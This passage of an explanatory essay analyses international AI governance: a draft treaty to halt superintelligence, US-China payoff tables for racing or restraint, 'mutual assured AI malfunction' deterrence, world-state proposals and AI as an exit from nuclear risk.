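The draft is meant to last until superintelligence can be built safely, which could take decades, according to the draft. The proposed conditions are that researchers have a record of success, over several years, in making AI pursue the aims people intend, that experts broadly agree the methods work, that there are safeguards against misuse, and that a single, internationally monitored project builds the more capable systems.

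These conditions are hard to turn into a test. Researchers could show that their methods work on permitted models, but those methods might still fail on stronger ones, and someone would eventually have to risk building a stronger one to find out. A shorter fixed term would be clearer, and Scher and his co-authors accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially. They prefer an agreement that can last longer because leaders could always end it early, while extending a shorter one might be difficult.

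The decision rule adds a political obstacle, because the United States and China would both have to agree before the limits could be raised. Either could therefore prolong the halt after the other thought it was safe to resume development, and a country that expected to fall behind once the race resumed would have a reason to do so. If one of them expected the other to leave the agreement first, it might start preparing in secret.

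A long halt also gives secret projects more time to succeed. If there is a 1% chance each year that one does, the chance of at least one success is about 10% over ten years and 26% over thirty. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders might at some point have to weigh that danger against the danger of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

### Would either government sign?

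Neither government looks ready to take strong joint action on AI. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, and he told reporters, "Whoever wins with AI wins." Xi speaks more often about keeping AI under human control, but his government is also trying to catch up. Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell University, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that the value they place on AI for global competition makes "aggressive action together" very difficult.

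The draft would also require different sacrifices from the two countries. Both would have to stop well below what their best companies can already do. The United States would therefore lose its lead, as Scher and his co-authors admit, and China would lose its chance to overtake. Investors and companies in both countries would lose a great deal of money.

Whether a treaty is nevertheless in their interest depends heavily on how dangerous they think AI is. Suppose each country would lose 100 in a catastrophe, which is equally likely whether one country races or both do. If there is no catastrophe, each country gains 10 when both race, but when only one races, it gains 20 and the other loses 10. If both stop, each gets 0. The table shows each country's average payoff.

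| Believed chance of catastrophe | Both stop | Both race | Race alone | Stop alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 4.5 | 14 | −14.5 |
| 12% | 0 | −3.2 | 5.6 | −20.8 |
| 25% | 0 | −17.5 | −10 | −32.5 |

At 5%, both governments would rather race than stop, so they would not see the lack of a treaty as a coordination failure, though people who think the danger is greater will see it as a terrible mistake. At 12%, both would gain from stopping together, but each would do better still by racing alone, so they are in a prisoner's dilemma and need a treaty with inspections and penalties. At 25%, neither wants to race alone, so they face an assurance problem in which each would stop if it were at least 60% sure the other would too.

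With these payoffs, the changes come at about 9% and 17%. Both levels would be much lower if leaders took extinction seriously as a possible result. If the loss from a catastrophe were 1,000 instead of 100, they would be about 1% and 2%. Scher and colleagues use roughly this logic to claim that even a 10% chance of extinction should be enough to motivate governments.

A government's behaviour doesn't show which row it is in, because in all three rows the best reply to a rival that races is to race. The leading companies face a similar problem. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both announced that they were slowing development, ABC News reported, but Anthropic's Dario Amodei also warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. A major AI power could still have an incentive to sign, but its leaders would first have to think the danger much greater than Trump's remarks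 suggest he does, and then believe that the other side thought so too.

Smaller agreements don't depend on this as much. Both governments would gain from keeping AI out of the hands of terrorists and from knowing how the other tests its models, even if they expected to keep racing. Scher and his co-authors propose reaching their full agreement in stages, beginning with openness and measures to build confidence. These early steps could also give inspectors experience before anything important depended on them. But governments may take the easy steps and stop there, as they have with most climate pledges.

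### Waiting for a crisis

Some analysts think governments will accept serious limits on AI only after a crisis, and some history supports this view. Washington and Moscow agreed on their hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests within a year of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol two years after scientists discovered the ozone hole over Antarctica.

But a crisis often gets governments to negotiate without getting them to agree. Hiroshima led to the Baruch plan, which failed, and COVID-19 led to a pandemic agreement that has still not taken effect. Governments have also acted without a disaster, as they did when they banned blinding laser weapons.

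An AI crisis might also make cooperation harder. If an AI system shut down a country's banks, its government might blame a rival and conclude that it needed stronger AI of its own. A smaller accident might look like an ordinary software fault. And if the worst fears about loss of control are right, the first real crisis could leave nobody able to negotiate. Scher and colleagues argue that an agreement has to come before anyone trains a dangerous model, because afterwards governments would have to control every copy of it as well as every attempt to build another.

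A frightening but survivable crisis might well change what leaders believe, which in the terms of the table could be enough to make them want a treaty. They would then have to write one quickly, with rivals they might blame for the crisis. Scher and his co-authors wrote their draft partly so that a text would be ready. Kelly and colleagues want Washington and Beijing to get used to talking before they need to, and the dialogue and the incident channel could help them do that.

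## Do nuclear-armed states make the risks of advanced AI unsolvable?

The United States and China, the two countries that matter most for any AI treaty, both have nuclear weapons. If either refused to sign, or signed and then cheated, other countries could not safely force it to comply. This suggests a pessimistic argument in five steps:

1. The world is safe from advanced AI only if every state able to build a dangerous system holds back.
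2. Some of those states have nuclear weapons.
3. Nobody can force a nuclear-armed state to hold back at an acceptable risk.
4. Voluntary restraint is unreliable, because a state may gain by racing while the others wait.
5. So no reliable solution exists as long as those states remain sovereign.

The second step is clearly true, and the conclusion follows if the other steps are true. But the argument depends heavily on what "reliable" means. In 1946 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted a guarantee of better than 99%, which hardly any arms treaty would have met. A fairer test is whether an agreement would make a catastrophe much less likely for as long as the danger lasts.

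The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a more general argument of this kind in a 2019 article on the "vulnerable world hypothesis". He suggested that at some level of technology, civilisation will almost certainly be devastated unless it first leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, the world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems, and at least a few people would be willing to cause a disaster. By devastation he meant the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade, according to the summary *Civilizational vulnerabilities*.

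Bostrom asked what would have happened if physicists had found how to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. An agreement among governments would not have been enough, because any angry individual could have destroyed a city. He concluded that only much stronger policing and global governance could stabilize a vulnerable world. The five-step argument is narrower because it concerns only states.

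### How many states have to comply?

At present, an agreement between the United States and China would cover most of the danger. An essay from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that a few major powers can often cooperate without a higher authority, because each knows the arrangement will probably collapse if it doesn't do its share. The essay cites the ozone treaty, which gives this argument some support. But it also suggests that a few large emitters could cut greenhouse gases this way, and so far they haven't.

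More states will be able to build dangerous systems as the technology gets cheaper. If better methods keep cutting the computing needed by about two-thirds a year, the rate assumed in the 2025 draft treaty, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $4 million in five years. Costs would fall more slowly if the two leading countries restrained their AI development, because their companies make many of the improvements, but the decline might not stop.

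Most of the newcomers would have no nuclear weapons, and the great powers could put heavy pressure on them, for example by refusing to sell them chips. Cheaper technology therefore makes AI harder to control mainly because, as Bostrom argues, too many people could build something dangerous.

An agreement can also help even if some countries don't join. Suppose five countries are building advanced AI and each has a 2% chance a year of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others. The total risk is about 9.6% a year. If three of them stop, it falls to about 4%, which is still far too high but less than half of what it was.

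### Force, and the threat of sabotage

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) considers it impossible to force nuclear-armed states to give up their nuclear weapons, and the failure to disarm North Korea supports this view. An AI treaty would require less, because a country that closed some data centres would still have its army and its nuclear weapons. Its leaders might resist just as hard, however, if they expected AI to decide the next war.

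Nuclear weapons may also be a smaller part of the problem than they seem. The United States and China would be extremely hard to coerce even if neither had them, because they have the world's two largest economies and are protected by distance, size and powerful armed forces. A conventional war between them could kill millions of people, and nobody would have an acceptable way to invade either country to shut down its data centres.

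Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, think states can stop each other's AI projects without invading. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI. They call their idea "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A government that tried to dominate the world through AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, so it would not try. The rivals would have several options, from mild to severe:

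| Action | Example |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading developers' messages and hacking their phones |
| Covert sabotage | Tampering with training so that the finished model performs badly |
| Open cyberattack | Disabling a data centre's cooling or power, or deleting code |
| Physical attack | Bombing a data centre or its power plant |
| Wider conflict | Attacking many data centres, or threatening targets unrelated to AI |

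Hendrycks and colleagues compare covert sabotage to Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. They doubt that a government could protect its project by moving it underground. Construction could take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and rivals could sabotage the site before it opened. They believe AI powers are already in this situation. To make it more stable, they recommend that governments make clear what would provoke an attack, build data centres far from cities, agree not to fortify them, and accept inspections so that rivals don't attack ordinary AI services by mistake.

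They reject a voluntary halt for roughly the reason in the fourth step. Militaries want the abilities that would trigger a halt, and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. They think treaties need a threat of force behind them, and that sabotage can provide that threat.

According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), such a threat would work only if rivals had a clear red line that they could monitor, the ability to damage a project that crossed it, and the will to do so. Companies' security would have to be strong enough to keep criminals from stealing a model but weak enough for foreign governments to see what was going on and interfere. According to the paper, governments would also be unlikely to develop the methods quickly enough.

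The red line may be the hardest of these conditions to meet. Hendrycks and colleagues are especially worried about fully autonomous AI research, which they distinguish from research in which AI helps people. But AI already does a growing share of the leading companies' research, so a company could move to full autonomy gradually, without giving its rivals an obvious moment to attack.

Covert sabotage also conflicts with deterrence. An attack that looks like a software fault is less likely to start a war, but developers who think the fault is their own will fix it and try again. Rivals would then have to keep attacking. If each attack has an 80% chance of delaying a project by a year, the chance of five successful delays in a row is about 33%.

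Nuclear-armed states have put up with limited attacks on their territory, as Russia did in Kursk, so bombing a data centre would not necessarily lead to nuclear war. But it would be a large gamble, especially if the other government saw the data centre as vital to its survival. The third step is too strong as it stands, because sabotage might delay a nuclear-armed state's project, though it probably couldn't make such a state hold back for decades.

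Nuclear weapons might even make cooperation easier. Kallenborn (2024), in *Why a nuclear weapons ban would threaten, not save, humanity*, argues that they prevent or limit great-power wars. A world war could destroy the institutions that governments need to cooperate on AI, and could push each side to build superintelligence for military use. He expects that if nuclear weapons had been abolished before such a war, the combatants would rush to rebuild them without the safeguards that make today's arsenals more stable. He therefore supports smaller arsenals but opposes quick and complete abolition.

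In a comment on the article, John Loretz replied that AI was already developing quickly and dangerously without a war. Joan Rohlfing of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) calls nuclear deterrence "risky by design", because it depends on a threat that might have to be carried out. Kallenborn himself partly credits alliances, trade and international organisations for peace, so it is hard to know how much is due to nuclear weapons. His argument is a good reason not to abolish them suddenly, but it doesn't show that they make governments cooperate on AI, since governments can be at peace and still race to develop it.

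### When two powers would hold back

A variant of the earlier AI race shows how much rivals must trust each other for voluntary restraint to work. If one of two rival powers races to build advanced AI and the other holds back, the racer gains 60 and the other loses 50. If both race, neither gets ahead. Whether one or both race, there is a probability *p* of a catastrophe in which each side loses 1,000.

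| One side's payoff | Other side holds back | Other side races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −50 − 1,000*p* |
| Race | 60 − 1,000*p* | −1,000*p* |

If the other side races, racing is better by 50, whatever *p* is. If the other side holds back, racing is better only if *p* is below 6%. The two powers therefore face a prisoner's dilemma when *p* is below 6%, since racing is always the better choice, and an assurance problem when *p* is higher, since each side does better by matching the other.

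Suppose *p* is 10%. A government that races gets −40 if the other holds back and −100 if the other races. A government that holds back gets 0 or −150. Holding back is better on average if the government is more than about 56% confident in its rival. The required confidence falls as the danger grows:

| Chance of catastrophe | Confidence needed to hold back |
|---|---|
| 7% | 83% |
| 10% | 56% |
| 20% | 26% |
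| 50% | 10% |

These figures apply when both governments agree on the danger. If one puts it at 10% and the other at 3%, the second will race whatever the first does. The first will expect this and race too, even though it thinks racing is a terrible idea. Shared evidence about the risk could therefore matter as much as trust.

Leaders might also accept risks that look absurd to everyone else. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials could tolerate a double-digit percentage chance of losing control of AI if the alternative were losing to a rival. They also cite the physicist Arthur Compton, who was far more cautious. Before the first atomic test, he set three in a million as the highest acceptable risk that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere. A government that gave up a gain of 60 to stay within that limit would have to count a catastrophe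 as a loss of about 20 million instead of 1,000.

The example also assumes that a second racer adds no danger. Suppose instead that each racer adds its own risk *p*, so that the total is 2*p* if both race. If its rival races, a government then gets −2,000*p* by racing too, and still gets −50 − 1,000*p* by holding back. Holding back is now better if *p* is above 5% when the rival races, and if *p* is above 6% when the rival holds back. Above 6%, each government should hold back whatever the other does, even without a treaty. The truth is probably between these two assumptions, since a second project adds some danger, but less if the first is already likely to end in disaster.

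The fourth step is weaker still once the two sides can monitor each other. Suppose *p* is 3%, so that without an agreement both would race. They agree to hold back, and one of them considers racing in secret. It gets 30 if the other never finds out, and −30 if the other finds out early and starts racing too. Cheating is therefore worse than holding back if the chance of early discovery is above 50%. Nobody has to use force, because the other side only has to resume its own programme, which it would then want to do anyway. The United States and the Soviet Union kept their missile limits partly in this way. Monitoring has to be better when leaders see less danger, and at *p* = 1% the chance of early discovery would have to be above about 83%. The method also fails if a cheat has too large a lead by the time its rival notices.

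The example treats each country as one decision-maker, but countries don't act as one on AI. A government may want to hold back while one of its companies continues in secret or lobbies against the limits. Cheaper technology would also bring in more players, and each additional player makes it less likely that everyone holds back. At *p* = 10%, a government could be confident enough to hold back with five rivals that are each 90% reliable, but not with six.

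### A score for how hard AI is

Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, is much more pessimistic about voluntary restraint. He identifies five conditions that make cooperation fail and rates how strongly each applies to various problems as low (10), medium (100), high (1,000) or extreme (10,000). His Tragedy Index is the fifth root of the product of the five ratings.

| | Number of actors | Harm to others | Pressure to defect | Shared loss | Difficulty of enforcement | Index |
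|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 3,981 |
| Nuclear-age security | 10 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Bank runs | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Dasdan claims in the paper's abstract that AI is "orders-of-magnitude" harder to coordinate on than climate change or nuclear weapons, but on the paper's index it is about four times harder. Even that figure depends on the index's scale, where each level is worth 10 times the one below, a multiple Dasdan concedes is somewhat arbitrary. If each level were worth twice the one below, AI would score only about 1.5 times as high as nuclear security.

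The ratings are also his own judgements, and small changes to them matter. He rates the number of actors as high for AI and low for nuclear security, although the leading AI developers are concentrated in two countries. If he rated it low for AI too, AI would score 1,585. He gives today's AI competition a score of about 1,000, but the ratings he lists for it also work out at 1,585. He also classes any score of 1,000 or more as an existential or terminal threat, which puts bank runs in the same category as nuclear war.

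More importantly, Dasdan builds into the index much of what it is supposed to show. He treats racing as the best choice whatever others do, but in the two-power example this stops being true once the danger passes 6%. He rates enforcement as structurally impossible for AI, yet suggests that controls on computing power could make verification partly possible. The five conditions are a useful checklist, but the scores are not evidence that AI is a harder problem than any governments have faced.

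### Would a world state be any better?

According to the argument, sovereignty is the problem, so one possible answer is to end it. Craig defends this answer for nuclear weapons. He thinks a state will disarm for good only if it is certain that every other state has, because a few hidden missiles could be decisive. In his view, only a world state that owned all the nuclear weapons and could stop anyone from building more would provide that certainty. The political scientist Hans Morgenthau had reached the same conclusion by 1960, but he saw no way to create such a state, because neither superpower would submit to a government it didn't control.

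Daniel Deudney, another political scientist, agrees that nuclear weapons are incompatible with the present system of separate states, but he fears that a world state could oppress its own citizens. He proposes that states restrain one another through strong arms control institutions. These would divide control over the weapons among several authorities and make the weapons slower to use. He also borrows the writer Jonathan Schell's idea that states should abolish nuclear weapons but keep the ability to rebuild them quickly, so that a state that cheated would gain no lasting advantage. A similar arrangement for AI might use the joint off-switches that Hendrycks and colleagues mention and prevent any government from controlling the largest data centres alone.

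Craig replies that somebody would have to run these institutions. Deudney wants a liberal order, and only the United States would be powerful enough to lead one, so Russia and China would reject it as Stalin rejected the Baruch plan. If they stayed outside, the members would have to remain armed against them, and the world would be much as it is now. An institution able to find every hidden bomb would also need many of the powers that Deudney wants to avoid. Most of these serious objections also apply to a world state. Craig answers that the great powers would have to compromise on a government that none of them dominates.

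Tyranny would be a greater danger under a world government than under any national one. The Cato Institute essay points out that people could not flee from a world dictatorship and that no free country would be left to overthrow it or set a better example. Better surveillance technology could help it last. If a democratic world government had a 1% chance each year of becoming a dictatorship, as the essay supposes, the risk over a century would be about 63%. The essay gives 37%, which is the chance that the government would stay democratic, so it understates the objection. Craig takes the danger seriously, but would rather look for ways to prevent tyranny than rely on a plan he thinks cannot work.

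A world state would also have to deal with members that wanted to leave. Pavković (2015), in *Can a World State Remove the Threat of Nuclear Annihilation?*, compares four answers and finds none fully convincing:

- **Let them go.** James Yunker would allow members to leave peacefully and keep their nuclear weapons. This avoids a war of secession but also leaves the nuclear danger in place.
- **Use force.** Amitai Etzioni would let a global authority use lethal force to disarm states, but he exempts Russia and the United States because they are too powerful.
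- **Threaten to rearm.** Schell and Deudney would rely on other states to rebuild their weapons too. That may not stop a state that is about to lose a conventional war.
- **Make it a crime.** Alexander Wendt expects people to share a common identity and the world state to punish secession. Pavković replies that a group under attack by its own government might fight back anyway.

Etzioni's exemption brings back the original problem, because the authority he proposes could not control the states that matter most. AI would make secession more dangerous in one respect, because a breakaway region might be able to take an advanced AI model with it by copying a file, whereas it would need uranium and factories to build a nuclear bomb.

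The great powers would first have to create the world state, and nobody could force them to. According to Craig's earlier essay *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008), the philosopher Bertrand Russell once argued for war against the Soviet Union as the only way to get a global government. Now that several states have nuclear weapons, such a war could cause the catastrophe it was meant to prevent. A world state would therefore need the consent of every nuclear-armed state. But a government willing to hand over its whole arsenal would probably also accept the much smaller sacrifice of limiting its data centres, so the conditions that made a world state possible would probably make an AI treaty possible first.

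Craig could answer that a world state, unlike a treaty, can offer states certainty that nobody else is cheating in return for their power. But states would get that certainty only after the transfer of power was complete. Until then, they would face the question of who has to give up power first, which defeated the Baruch plan.

Jebari and Adler (2025), in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, argue that some kind of world system will probably emerge, perhaps as a world state or a close union of states. They expect it to reduce the risks from AI by ending military competition between great powers and making cooperation easier. They also discuss the political scientist John Mearsheimer's view that states will never peacefully give up their independence to institutions that serve the powerful. Jebari and Adler leave that objection to others, although it is the most important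 one for this question.

Even if they are right, the system may come too late. Wendt guesses that a world state will take about 200 years. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk of human extinction or irreversible collapse at about one in six this century. If the risk were the same in the next century, the chance of such a disaster within 200 years would be about 31%. If advanced AI arrives within a few decades, a system that takes two centuries to develop would not exist in time to control it.

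### Could AI itself be the way out?

Macias, an economist who worked at Spain's central bank, argued in *Artificial Intelligence as exit strategy from the age of acute existential risk*, a post from April 2023, that the nuclear danger is a reason to develop AI more capable than people, and to do so quickly. He accepts that human governments are too unreliable to live with nuclear weapons for long. He hopes that such an AI could propose better policies than people can, that it would have no national interest of its own, and that countries following its advice would do so well that others would want to join them. He thinks anyone who wants to ban it should offer another way out of the nuclear danger.

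A reader named Wagner replied that AI might be the greater danger. He suggested a yearly risk of nuclear war of around 0.5%, or about 14% over thirty years, and thought the risk from AI over the same period could well be higher. A nuclear war would probably leave survivors, while an AI out of human control might not. Wagner would pause development for a few years and then spend a decade making AI safe. At his suggested yearly risk, ten more years would carry about a 5% risk of nuclear war. The delay would be worth it if it reduced the risk of an AI catastrophe by more than five percentage points. A smaller reduction would be enough if an AI catastrophe would be worse than a nuclear war.

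Macias answered that the survivors of a nuclear war would probably live under brutal military governments and fight more wars. If recovery took 1,000 years and a major war came every 150, civilisation would never recover. Wagner partly agreed, but did not think this was a reason to rush. He put some hope in better institutions, such as governments that use betting markets to predict the effects of policies. Macias doubted that Russia, China or North Korea would adopt them, because their rulers would lose power. Wagner pointed out that Russia and China had abandoned central planning after it caused them to fall behind other countries, though he admitted that rulers give up political power less readily than economic control.

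Macias is right that delay has a downside, and people who propose a long halt should take it into account. But his plan works only if developers can make the AI safe, which is in doubt. It also doesn't solve the problem of nuclear-armed states. If an American company built an AI that was fit to govern the world, Russia and China would have little reason to believe it was neutral, and they might try to sabotage it before it was finished.

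### The version that survives

The evidence supports a weaker conclusion than the one in the fifth step. As long as several nuclear-armed states can build dangerous AI, nobody can guarantee safety by force, so any solution depends on those states choosing to keep it. They are more likely to do so if their leaders agree that the danger is high, if each side can detect cheating early, and if few others can build the same systems. These conditions don't require any state to give up sovereignty, but none is fully in place today.

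Whether such a solution is good enough depends on how long it has to last. An agreement with a 2% chance of breaking down each year has about an 82% chance of lasting ten years but only a 36% chance of lasting fifty. People will always know how to build nuclear weapons, so a ban on them would have to last indefinitely. Limits on AI might be needed only until researchers learn how to control more capable systems. If that takes about ten years, an imperfect agreement could prevent most of the danger, but if it takes fifty or proves impossible, the pessimistic argument is much closer to the truth.
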